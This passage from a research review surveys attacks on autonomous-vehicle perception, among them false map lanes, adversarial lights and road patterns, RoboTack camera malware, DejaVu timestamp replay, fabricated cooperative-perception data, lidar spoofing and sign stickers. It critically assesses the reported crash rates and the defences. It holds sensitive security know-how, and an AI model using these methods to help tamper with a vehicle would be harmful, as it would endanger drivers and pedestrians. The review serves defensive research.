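The figures for no attack are high because the teams chose difficult scenes. The targeting also adds less than the table suggests. When Lou and colleagues chose the light's position by random search, without using their knowledge of the symmetry problem, 22% of scenes had an unsafe path. Much of the increase from 10% to 27% therefore seems to come from strong light near the road, wherever the turn is.

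TwinIR had similar effects on two other mapping models, with unreachable destinations in 51% and 53% of scenes and unsafe paths in 32% and 33%. Lou and colleagues found that adding lidar to the cameras in one model weakened the single-light and patch attacks but did not stop them.

A third attack uses the appearance of the road surface. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a program that searches for shadows, wet patches and other ordinary-looking changes that mislead the mapping model. It uses an image generator to make slightly different versions of real camera images, and looks for the version that does the most damage to the map. The generator has to keep the road layout the same. The attacker needs full access to the mapping model.

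MIRAGE could remove real road edges or add false ones. In the removal test, MapTR detected an average of 3.4 edges per scene instead of 8.1, and 52% of the planned paths crossed an edge that MapTR had detected in the original images. In the addition test, MIRAGE added an average of 1.9 false edges per scene, and in 33% of scenes the planned path stopped well short of its goal or swerved by more than 3.5 metres.

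The paper's most striking figure, that removing edges corrupted 96% of planned paths, means little because it counts every path that the planner scored even slightly worse. By the same measure, a roadside patch meant to add false edges corrupted 87% of paths, although it hardly changed the number of edges on the map. The off-road figure of 52% is more informative, but it needs to be compared with the rate without an attack, which reached 28% in a group of 50 scenes that Wang and colleagues picked because MapTR did especially badly on them.

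All three teams also tried their attacks outdoors. Lou and colleagues drove a test vehicle to eight asymmetrical places. The light removed the turn from the map at all eight, and the patch did so at seven. Without an attack, the turn was missing at one. Making the turn appear early worked at only three places with the light and two with the patch. At night, the light could still remove a turn, but the patches failed. In one case, a passing vehicle blocked the camera's view of the turn and accidentally caused the same error.

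TwinIR also changed the map on a test vehicle, but the conditions favoured the attack. The cameras had no infrared filter, and the vehicle drove at no more than 10 km/h. The paper shows successful attacks but does not give the number of attempts.

For MIRAGE, the researchers drew two of the program's patterns by hand in chalk on a closed road. One made a lane divider disappear from the map. The other was meant to add a road edge, but produced a fragment of one along with a pedestrian crossing that didn't exist. The researchers report no test with random chalk marks, so it is hard to tell how much the specific pattern mattered. In all three outdoor tests, they recorded images and examined the resulting map, but did not let a car use it to drive.

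A false map of this kind could also be stored if a car uploaded it to a shared map. Lou and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test it. Requiring dozens of cars to confirm a change would protect less than usual here, because every car that passes a painted pattern or patch could record the same error.

### How far live sensors would correct a false map

The Waseda simulation provides little evidence on whether live sensors can correct false map entries. Autoware takes its lane lines from the map, so the simulated car probably had no other record of where the lane ended. Sato and colleagues think the cameras, lidar and radar of a real car might compensate for some false entries, but they left this for later work. They expect less help where the sensors detect little of the lane markings, including at junctions where the painted lines stop.

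The car's localisation would probably not reveal a reshaped lane either. Autoware works out the car's position by matching lidar readings to a stored point cloud, which is separate from the map of lanes. If an intruder alters only the lanes, the match remains good, and the software combines a correct position with a false lane edge.

Comparing the stored lanes with a map built from live images seems a more promising check, but the live maps are not yet very accurate. Wang and colleagues ran MapTR on 6,008 unaltered samples, and it missed at least one road edge or lane divider in 97.5% of them, though most of the errors were minor. A car that flagged every mismatch with its stored map would raise false alarms almost constantly. A more tolerant rule might miss a shift of 0.6 metres, which is enough to take the car in the Waseda experiment slightly over the edge of its real lane. A centreline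 that leads into the opposite lane should be much easier to detect.

Live sensors can also limit the harm without correcting the map. If a false lane takes the car over the centre line, an oncoming vehicle should still appear on the live object list, and the planner can brake for it if the sensors detect it early enough. On an empty road, the car would have nothing to brake for and would keep following the false lane.

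The industry has presented maps as a way to correct sensor errors in reading speed limits. After the McAfee test, Mobileye, which made the cameras, said that autonomous vehicles would use other data, such as crowdsourced maps, as well as sensing (Fortune, 2020). A correct map could have exposed the false 85 mph reading. But if the software gives priority to the map, an intruder can change the map instead of using a sticker, and if it gives priority to the camera, the sticker works again. Taking the lower of the two limits would prevent speeding in both cases, but either attack could still slow the car down.

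## Simulated tampering with live and shared obstacle data

The live object list changes so quickly that an intruder has to falsify it repeatedly, and at a moment when the error matters. Simulators are suited to studying these attacks because researchers can repeat one traffic situation hundreds of times and vary only the attack.

### Malware that waits for the right moment

In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a program called RoboTack on Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. The simulated car detected obstacles with two cameras and a lidar. RoboTack makes barely perceptible changes to camera images before they reach the driving software, so that the detector places a car or pedestrian too far to one side. It can make an obstacle in the lane seem to leave it, make one beside the lane seem to enter it, or make an obstacle disappear.

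The attack exploits the Kalman filter in Apollo's tracker. The filter predicts an obstacle's position, compares the prediction with the new measurement and estimates a position between the two. It is designed for measurement errors that average out to zero. RoboTack adds errors that all point the same way, so the tracked position drifts. Each error is small enough to pass for the detector's normal noise.

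To time the attack, RoboTack uses a measure called the safety potential,

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs for a comfortable stop. A small neural network, trained on earlier simulated attacks, predicts what δ will be after an attack lasting k camera frames. Its inputs are the current δ and the obstacle's relative speed and acceleration. RoboTack looks for the smallest k that brings δ below a chosen threshold, and attacks only if k is short enough to look like an ordinary detection failure.

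The intruder needs Apollo's source code and a way to read and change the camera feed, such as a device on the camera's network cable. Jha and colleagues deliberately did not specify how the intruder would get this access. They cite an earlier demonstration on a separate car camera that sent its images unencrypted, but their simulations did not test a break-in.

The team ran 851 simulations with RoboTack's timing and another 851 in which the same kinds of attack began at a random time and lasted a random number of frames.

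| Simulated attack | Crashes, chosen timing | Crashes, random timing | Emergency braking, chosen timing | Emergency braking, random timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car ahead disappears | 31.7% | 4.4% | 53.5% | 11.6% |
| Car ahead seems to leave the lane | 17.3% | 2.8% | 37.3% | 7.3% |
| Crossing pedestrian disappears | 82.6% | 10.4% | 94.4% | 39.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to leave the lane | 84.1% | 3.5% | 97.8% | 6.6% |
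| Parked car seems to enter the lane | – | – | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| Pedestrian beside the lane seems to enter it | – | – | 78.5% | 48.1% |
| All runs | 52.6% | 5.1% | 75.2% | 27.0% |

The overall crash rates cover the 568 runs in each group that had a real obstacle to hit. Good timing made crashes about ten times as common and emergency braking nearly three times as common. The paper's headline claim of 33 times as much emergency braking comes from a much weaker comparison, with 131 runs in which the target and type of attack were also random and the traffic was different. Only 3 of those runs led to emergency braking.

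The team counted a run as a crash if δ fell below 4 metres, because the simulator stopped whenever the car came that close to an obstacle. Some of these runs might have ended in a near miss rather than a collision. The same rule applied to both groups, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the crash rate itself.

Pedestrians were much easier targets than cars. Across the two attacks on each, the crash rate was 83% for pedestrians and 22% for cars. Apollo's lidar detected pedestrians only at fairly short range, so at longer range there was less lidar data to contradict the altered images. Making a pedestrian disappear typically took 14 altered frames, just under a second of video, while a car took 48 frames, or 3.2 seconds.

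### Genuine sensor data that arrives late

An intruder can also falsify the object list by passing off old sensor data as new. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues call this attack DejaVu in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Software that combines camera and lidar data uses timestamps to match images with lidar readings. If an old lidar reading carries a new timestamp, the software pairs it with the current image and may place obstacles where they used to be.

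DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's internal network. From there, an attacker could disrupt the clocks that synchronise the sensors, forge timestamps from a compromised sensor unit, or join the ROS 2 network and pose as a sensor.

The team first delayed data in two public collections of recorded drives, KITTI and nuScenes, and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many real objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Delaying the lidar by one frame, about a tenth of a second in KITTI, lowered the score of a detector called MVXNet from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars (a drop of 88.5%) and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera by up to five frames made almost no difference, so MVXNet evidently relies mainly on lidar.

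Autoware also uses BEVFusion, a newer detector. Its score for cars in nuScenes fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with a one-frame lidar delay, and to 9.6 when the camera was also late. A five-frame delay was no worse than a one-frame delay, although the cars should have moved much further in that time. Shahriar and colleagues do not explain this, which is a reason to be cautious about the BEVFusion figures.

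Object tracking had the opposite weakness. A program that follows cars from frame to frame lost 73% of its tracking accuracy when the camera was three frames late, but hardly any when only the lidar was late.

Next, the team built a small version of a car's network from three Raspberry Pi computers, which acted as the camera, the lidar and the program that combines their data. The attacker added five seconds to the timestamps of eleven lidar messages, and the combining program matched them with the wrong images. This confirmed that forged timestamps can make the standard ROS 2 matching tool pair data incorrectly. But the test ran at only one frame a second and involved no driving.

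Finally, the team ran Autoware in the AWSIM simulator, on a map of the same Tokyo district that Sato and colleagues used for their false lanes. A malicious program on the ROS 2 network recorded point clouds from three lidars and resent them with new timestamps, just before the genuine messages were due. In one case the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at a junction. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Old lidar data also disrupted localisation, and the car drove into a kerb.

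These cases show that late data can cause a crash in a full driving system, but not how often. Shahriar and colleagues don't report the number of runs or a crash rate for Autoware. They also point out that irregular delays in a real car's network could make the attack harder to time.

### Three ways for vehicles to share what they detect

RoboTack and DejaVu both need access to the victim's own vehicle. Cooperative perception gives an attacker another option, because the victim accepts data from other vehicles. They can share it at three stages of processing:

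| Method | What vehicles share | How an attacker could falsify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early fusion | Raw lidar points | Add or replace points so that they form, or hide, an object |
| Intermediate fusion | Feature maps, the grids of numbers that a detector calculates before it identifies objects | Change the numbers around a chosen place |
| Late fusion | Finished boxes that mark each object | Send a false box |

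Late fusion needs the least bandwidth but discards the most detail. Most research concerns intermediate fusion, which is a compromise between the two.

### Inventing and removing vehicles in shared data

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker controls one participating vehicle, including its software. The vehicle has valid credentials, so checking signatures doesn't stop the attack. For intermediate fusion, the paper also assumes that the attacker knows the detection model, which is realistic if every participant runs a copy.

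To add a fake car to raw lidar data, the attacker calculates where the vehicle's own laser beams would have hit it and replaces the real points with the calculated ones. To remove a real car, the attacker covers it with points from an odd shape that the detector does not recognise as a vehicle. For feature maps, an optimisation program adjusts the numbers in the map near the target. The program uses the previous frame to prepare each change, so the false data arrive on time.

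The team tested each attack on 300 simulated traffic scenes from OPV2V, a public dataset. Each scene lasted ten frames and had three to five cooperating vehicles, with the target within 30 metres of the victim. For comparison, the team repeated an earlier attack by Tu and colleagues, designed to cause as many detection errors as possible anywhere in the scene.

| Attack | Success at the chosen place | Change in average precision elsewhere |
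| --- | --- | --- |
| Early fusion, invent | 86.0% | −0.4 points |
| Early fusion, remove | 87.3% | −0.5 points |
| Intermediate fusion, invent | 90.0% | −2.0 points |
| Intermediate fusion, remove | 99.3% | −3.9 points |
| Late fusion, invent | 98.7% | 0 |
| Late fusion, remove | 0.3% | 0 |
| Earlier attack, invent | 21.7% | −62.8 points |
| Earlier attack, remove | 14.0% | −61.8 points |

With late fusion, an attacker can easily add a false box but can rarely remove a real car, because the car stays on the list if even one honest vehicle reports it. The test for adding a car was lenient, since any overlap between the detected box and the chosen location counted as a success.

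To see how a car would respond, Zhang, Jin and colleagues recorded eight scenes with three real cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan. They simulated the attacks on the recordings and passed the results to Apollo. In one scene, the attacker added a false vehicle crossing the victim's path as the victim turned right. The false vehicle appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In another, the attacker hid a car approaching from behind as the victim pulled out of a parking space. The hidden car reappeared in the last five frames, too late for Apollo to avoid it, and the software reported a collision.

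### Catching a false report by comparing views

The same team designed a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and shares the result as an occupancy map. If one vehicle marks an area as occupied and another marks it as free, one of them is wrong.

An attacker could avoid such a contradiction by sharing a false occupancy map that agrees with the others, so CAD also compares the combined map with the final object list. A listed car in an area marked as free is probably fake, while an occupied patch of road with no listed object suggests that someone has removed one.

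According to the paper's summary, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the results table gives 81% to 84% for the individual attacks. CAD can work only where at least one honest vehicle can see the location. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. Coverage would presumably be lower on a quiet road with few participating vehicles.

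A warning also has to come early enough. In the Mcity scenes, CAD detected the attacks at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time, 2 metres less than the stopping distance calculated earlier. It would still hit a stationary obstacle, but at about 18 km/h, which would prevent most of the harm.

### Attacks that avoid the comparison

Newer attacks are designed to leave less evidence. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, observed that earlier attacks created many false objects, which defences based on agreement between vehicles easily detect. Their attack puts its errors in the victim's blind spots, where the victim cannot check them. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* extends the method to attackers who do not know the victim's detection model,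 and proposes a defence that uses each vehicle's past behaviour.

However, hiding errors in blind spots makes them less dangerous. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, found that the nearest false object in a typical Pretend Benign scene was more than 20 metres from the victim, and that blind-spot targets are often several lanes away. Their attack, PosePert, instead moves a real, visible vehicle near the victim by no more than half a metre per frame.

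CAD usually misses a sideways shift of half a metre. The version that Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested ignores contradictions smaller than about 2.7 square metres, and moving a 4-metre-long car sideways by half a metre creates a contradiction of only 2 square metres. But the tracker may treat several such shifts as the start of a lane change. In the team's tests, half-metre shifts produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which led to a prediction error of roughly 3 to 5 metres over the next two seconds.

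The attacker controls one participating vehicle and knows the detection model but not the victim's tracker or planner. On 102 simulated scenes, the attack brought the predicted path of a neighbouring car within 3 metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the software and on how much the attacker knew about the prediction program. On 45 scenes recorded with real vehicles, the figure was 7% to 11%. The team chose 3 metres as the distance at which driving software would brake hard.

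They also tested how a car responded to the attack in the CARLA simulator. When a car in the next lane seemed to move over, the victim braked needlessly in 9 of 12 runs and slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h. When a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane seemed to be outside it, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. The paper shows one collision but does not report the total. With only ten runs, the true rate of late braking could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

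Defences that compare whole feature maps also have trouble with PosePert. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) introduced SOMBRA, an attack that removes objects, and LUCIA, a defence that gives less weight to vehicles whose feature maps differ from the rest. PosePert changes less than 0.3% of the map, so LUCIA barely reduces the attacker's weight. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore compare the data only around objects that could affect the victim's path. Their method detected 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated scenes, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only about half of the attacks in the real recordings.

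No single defence seems to work well against every attack. According to *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), LUCIA detects SOMBRA, which changes the whole feature map, very well, but is much worse at detecting attacks that change only a small area. Another defence, MATE, detects more removals but wrongly flags many honest vehicles. MATE also combines evidence from all the objects a vehicle reports, so an attacker who reports everything else accurately can falsify one object without being detected.

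An attacker might turn these defences against an honest vehicle. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a roadside object that a detector recognises from some angles but not others. One honest vehicle fails to report the object while the others do, so a defence that checks for disagreement may treat it as the attacker. If the other vehicles then ignored its data, they would lose a genuine view of the road.

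### Slow processing and knock-on effects

Shared data can also delay the victim's perception instead of falsifying it. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) made cooperative perception more than 90 times slower on a test system in a real vehicle, so that each frame took over 3 seconds to process. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in 3 seconds. Unlike DejaVu, this attack needs no access to the victim's internal network. However, the result covers only processing time, and a car that runs a separate perception program for its own sensors could still brake in time.

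One false message can also affect vehicles that never receive it. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, 374 of which sent false messages. Another 150 could change speed in response to messages about other vehicles' movements or emergency braking. The team ran the simulation eleven times: once without attacks, once for each of nine groups of attacks, and once with all nine together. Every group led vehicles to change speed. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then accurately reported its new movement, which made another vehicle react too.

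The simulation is more useful for tracing such chains of events than for estimating crash rates. Gaber and colleagues switched off message security. They also switched off the simulator's normal check for a safe following speed while a vehicle was following a command based on messages. In a real car, sensor data might override the same command.

### Why lower detection accuracy is not a crash rate

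A detection score averages over many objects and frames, but a crash usually depends on one object during a few seconds. DejaVu's 88.5% fall in detection score therefore does not mean that 88.5% of cars would disappear from the object list, or that crashes would rise by a similar amount.

Part of the fall may come from cars that the detector found but put in slightly the wrong place. Tests usually count a detection only if its box overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, a lidar delay of a tenth of a second makes a car appear 1 metre too far forward. If the car is 4 metres long, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. A test that requires 0.7 would count the car as missed, but the planner would still have it on its list and would probably brake for it.

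The danger also depends on whether the misses are spread out or concentrated on particular objects. Suppose a detector finds obstacles in only 30% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a particular van in ten frames in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the detector instead always finds 30% of obstacles and never finds the rest, the chance is 70%. The second case is far more dangerous, although the average detection rate is the same.

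Average precision can also fail to show whether an attack has removed a particular car. In tests by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, an earlier attack reduced average precision to nearly 1% but removed the chosen car in only 14% of scenes. Their own attack on feature maps removed it in 99.3% of scenes, while accuracy elsewhere fell by less than 4 points. The earlier attack might still cause a lot of needless braking, because it added an average of 56 false objects per frame.

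RoboTack provides the clearest evidence that accuracy alone cannot predict crashes. The same kinds of image changes led to a crash in 5.1% of runs when they were randomly timed and 52.6% when they were deliberately timed. The higher figure applies only when the malware already controls the camera feed and a car or pedestrian is in the way. Jha and colleagues do not estimate how often intruders gain that control or how often such traffic situations arise, both of which researchers would need to know to convert the figure into a crash rate per kilometre.

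## Tests on physical vehicles

About 90% of experiments on cyberattacks against self-driving vehicles are run in simulators, according to *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Tallinn University of Technology. Tests on physical vehicles cost more and can injure people, so researchers usually make few runs, drive slowly or use small machines. The attacker tampers with data in only a few of these tests. In most, the attacker spoofs a sensor or changes only the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign.

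### The Tallinn shuttle in simulation

The university in Tallinn has a small driverless shuttle that runs Autoware with a planner called OpenPlanner. Roberts and co-workers studied how false obstacles affect the shuttle while it overtakes a slower vehicle. They modelled lidar spoofing, in which an attacker at the roadside sends false points to the shuttle's front lidar but doesn't touch its software or stored data.

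The team first measured how well the shuttle overtook without an attack, using digital copies of the shuttle and its test site that they built in the CARLA simulator. In the 15 scenarios, the other vehicle started 15 to 25 metres ahead and drove at 1 to 2.5 m/s (4 to 9 km/h). Over 50 runs of each scenario, the shuttle overtook safely only 43.9% of the time, with success rates ranging from 10% to 86%, so the planner was often unsafe even with correct data.

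They then attacked the most reliable scenario, in which the other vehicle started 15 metres ahead and drove at 2.1 m/s. They tried nine versions of the attack, which differed in the number of false points, how often and for how long the attacker sent them, and where the attack began. They ran each version 50 times.

| Outcome | Without attack | With attack (mean of nine versions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
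| Safe overtaking | 86% | 27.8% |
| Collision | 4% | 34.2% |
| Passed within 0.5 m | 0% | 22.4% |
| Emergency braking | 6% | 13.1% |
| Did not finish | 4% | 2.4% |

The invented obstacle here mainly caused collisions rather than braking. The perception software grouped the false points into an object on the shuttle's left. OpenPlanner chooses between several parallel paths, and the false object blocked those on the left, so the shuttle swung right too early and cut in on the vehicle it was passing. Roberts attributes many of the collisions to the planner's failure to predict that vehicle's movement.

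The results of the nine versions varied widely around the average. One left the success rate almost unchanged at 82%, while the others reduced it to between 10% and 36%. Roberts considers the number of false points an important influence on collisions, but the collision rate did not consistently rise or fall with that number. It averaged 41% with 50 points, 18% with 150 and 44% with 300.

Choosing the best of 15 scenarios probably exaggerated the difference slightly, because some of the 86% may have been luck. When the other vehicle drove at the same speed but started further ahead, the shuttle succeeded in 82% and 72% of runs, both far above 27.8%.

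The team also attacked the scenario with the lowest success rate. The results table has zeros in every column for three of the nine versions, although each run must have had some outcome, so averages for that scenario are unusable.

### The Tallinn shuttle on the road

The team next tested the shuttle on a private road. They considered a moving car too dangerous, because pedestrians and other vehicles used the site, so the shuttle had to pass a parked one. The results table lists five runs:

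| Test | Runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 2 | One safe pass, one at 0.42 m |
| Attack | 2 | One safe pass, one at 0.38 m |
| Attack from an adjusted angle | 1 | A pass at 0.32 m |

The shuttle never hit the car, but the team counted any pass closer than 0.5 metres as a safety violation. For the last run, they changed the angle of the attack so that the false points appeared closer to the shuttle's path.

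The shuttle passed closer to the parked car under attack, but five runs are too few to establish that the attack was the cause. The two runs without an attack differed by at least 8 centimetres, since the safe one must have left at least half a metre. The attacked runs came only 4 and 10 centimetres closer than the worse of those two. Because the car was parked, the tests also could not reproduce the main danger in the simulations, which was the shuttle cutting in on a moving vehicle.

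Roberts's account of the road runs describes no laser equipment, so the team may have added the false points in software. If so, the runs tested how the shuttle reacts to false lidar data, but not whether a roadside attacker could produce that data.

The shuttle could also detect false obstacles without an attack. When it turned, its body leaned on the suspension and tilted the lidar, which could make the software mistake part of the ground for an object. The shuttle might brake for such an object just as it would for a spoofed one. Roberts sent the results to OpenPlanner's developers, who replied that the planner was still in development and that they were moving to a newer version of Autoware.

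### False position data on the same planner

Roberts and colleagues also simulated tampering with the data sent to OpenPlanner. They assumed that an intruder inside the shuttle's network could change or delay the messages that give the planner the shuttle's own position. The obstacle data stay correct, but the planner miscalculates where the shuttle is in relation to the obstacles.

Without tampering, the simulated shuttle overtook safely in 51.6% of 300 runs. A sideways error of 20 to 25 centimetres reduced the success rate to 24% and raised the collision rate from 4.6% to 24%. With an error of about a metre, the shuttle never overtook safely. Delaying the position messages by 0.3 seconds hardly changed the success rate, but it raised the collision rate to 20%. A delay of one second reduced the success rate to 29% and led to collisions in 41% of runs.

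Small position errors may be more useful to an intruder than large ones, because they are harder to tell from normal measurement noise. The team had seen the physical shuttle behave as the simulated one did with a one-metre error, and someone had to brake manually. Roberts doesn't attribute that incident to an attack.

### Altered settings in a scale-model car

Scale models let researchers tamper with a moving vehicle's data without endangering anyone. In *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, Tsai and Hariri used the QCar 2, a one-tenth-scale car whose main computer handles both perception and driving decisions. They assumed that an attacker could change settings on this computer, such as the minimum confidence score for reporting an object or the label given to a stop sign. This is an indirect form of data tampering, because the attacker changes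 the settings that produce the live records instead of the records themselves.

Ten seconds into a run with the physical car, the researchers changed a setting called "stop sign count" from 5 to 100, and the car failed to stop at the sign. The setting appears to be the number of times the car must detect a stop sign before it responds. The car processed about ten images a second, so five detections would take half a second and 100 would take ten seconds, by which time the car would probably have passed the sign.

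Tsai and Hariri also tested a recovery system. It regularly calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the car's settings, detection model and programs, and compares it with a trusted value. If the two differ, the car switches to a backup copy with the correct settings. With this system running, the car recognised the stop sign and braked.

| Measure | With recovery | Without recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
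| Successful runs | 27 of 30 (90%) | 0% |
| Traffic violations per kilometre | 5.56 | 16.67 |
| Time to first violation | More than 10 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

In a separate timing test, the system detected the change in 0.001 seconds and switched to the backup in 0.002 seconds. The violation rates may come from very few events, since they match one violation and three violations over 180 metres. The paper labels the figures in the table as estimates and doesn't make clear how many of the 30 runs used the physical car and how many used its virtual version.

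Recovery became less reliable as speed increased. The car still responded to stop signs, but at 1.75 m/s it avoided a pedestrian in only one test. Tsai and Hariri treat this speed as equivalent to 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) in a full-size car.

That conversion makes braking look easier than it is. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at a tenth of the speed needs only a hundredth of the distance if it brakes equally hard. The model road is a tenth of the normal size, so the model has ten times as much room relative to its braking distance as a full-size car. The QCar tests are better evidence that the software can recover quickly than that a real car would stop in time.

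### False data in robots

*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports a test on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged walking robot, in which an attack changed the route planner's data to place a false obstacle on the planned route. The attack always left another route open, so the robot could take a detour instead of stopping. The researchers built the attack into the robot's own route-planning software, so they tested what an intruder could do after gaining access, not how hard it would be to gain access.

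*SLAMSpoof* (2025) used sensor spoofing rather than data tampering. It attacked a moving robot's lidar from outside, and the false readings caused the robot's software to miscalculate its position.

### Stickers and steering in a Tesla

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Tencent Keen Security Lab, describes one of the best-known early tests on a production car. The lab studied Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software.

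In the test most relevant to road-object data, the lab changed only the scene, by sticking a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. Autopilot interpreted them as the continuation of a lane line, and the car followed this false line into the oncoming lane. According to the lab, the car chose its lane using only its cameras. Software that identified the lane as one for oncoming traffic could have ignored the stickers.

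Hiding a real lane line from the software was harder. The lab managed it with patches around the line, but thought a driver would notice them. It suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and partly covered lines. That training would help the car recognise damaged lines, but might also make it more likely to mistake a few stickers for a line.

To design these patches, the lab changed data inside the car. It had already gained full control of the Autopilot computer through earlier security flaws, so it could replace camera images before the vision software processed them. Some altered images made a lane line disappear from the software's output. This came close to tampering with a lane record in a production car, but the lab doesn't report driving the car on the replaced images.

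The lab also used its control of the Autopilot computer to steer the car with a wireless gamepad, changing steering commands rather than road-object data. With cruise control on, it could steer without restriction even at high speed. An intruder with this much access would have little need to fake a lane or obstacle, unless they wanted a crash to look like a perception error.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies in a summary accompanying the research. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the steering attack with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported this work, and knew of no affected customers. It dismissed the sticker test as "not a real-world concern" because a driver could always take over. This reasoning relies on an attentive driver and would not apply to a Level 4 vehicle.

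### What happened in the McAfee test

McAfee's test with a 35 mph sign also changed only the scene. The team began with four stickers designed to fool an image classifier in its laboratory, then tried using fewer. Eventually, a strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car's camera read the sign as 85 mph.

According to McAfee, the cruise control began to accelerate the car towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it reached that speed. This contradicts MIT Technology Review's report that the car gained the full 50 mph. The test confirmed that a false sign reading could change the car's speed, but not that the car would have reached 85 mph on a real road.

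The acceleration seemed to happen only when the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever to switch the system on, which set the speed to the limit that the car had read. McAfee found no such weakness in a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera, though it described that testing as very limited. McAfee called its work "highly academic" and, as Fortune reported, did not consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists.

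### Sign recognition in four production cars

Keen and McAfee concentrated on Teslas. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from popular brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they list five possible models without saying which four they tested.

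The researchers changed only the scene, using printed patches designed to stop a camera from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They used three attack methods from earlier research, each in two versions. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches using publicly available detection models and hoped the patches would also work on the cars.

Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and patch. The team drove each combination three times on the roof of a car park and checked whether the car displayed the sign. The patch hid the sign on every drive in two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car. In the other 28, the car displayed the sign every time.

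The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tested their patches on detection models they had not designed them for. The most successful method in the earlier research, which had a rate of 89.8%, failed on all four cars. The low overall rate is convincing, but three runs are too few to give a reliable rate for any one combination. A patch that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as about 63%.

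The cars drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h) for safety, which may have made hiding a sign harder. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to the sign. At 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds, so the camera has far fewer chances to recognise the sign.

The team estimated that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems high because it counts every car sold by five brands, not just the tested models.

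### How long cars remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that many patches failed because the cars store detected signs in memory. To test this, they placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These three kept the sign in memory until they passed its position, however long that took.

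The cars displayed a stop sign only until they passed it. They did not display a new speed limit until they passed its sign, which is where the limit takes effect.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to invent one. A patch has to work during the whole approach, because one correct reading is enough for the car to remember the sign. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack works on each stretch with probability x. The chances of success are then

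hiding a sign: xᵐ

inventing a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five stretches, the results are:

| Success on each stretch | Chance of hiding a sign | Chance of inventing a sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | Over 99.9% |

When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to patches they had measured outdoors, the success rate of one hiding method fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. But the formula treats the stretches as independent. A patch that fools the camera at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance of fooling it at 15 metres, so the formula may underestimate how often hiding works.

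Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks. One car did not remember signs, yet all six combinations tested on it failed. The only car that the patches fooled did remember them. The researchers could not inspect the cars' software to find out why that car was more vulnerable.

These tests also do not show how a car would combine a sign with its map. The team put up the signs only for the experiment, so no map could have contained them. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the brands they tested and found no evidence that sign recognition used any source except the camera.

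Later tests support the prediction that inventing a sign is easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used an image generator to design posters that a camera would read as a traffic sign but most people would not. The team drove two production cars past posters designed to resemble a 5 km/h sign or a "children crossing" sign, with ten runs in each scenario. Before each new run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear.

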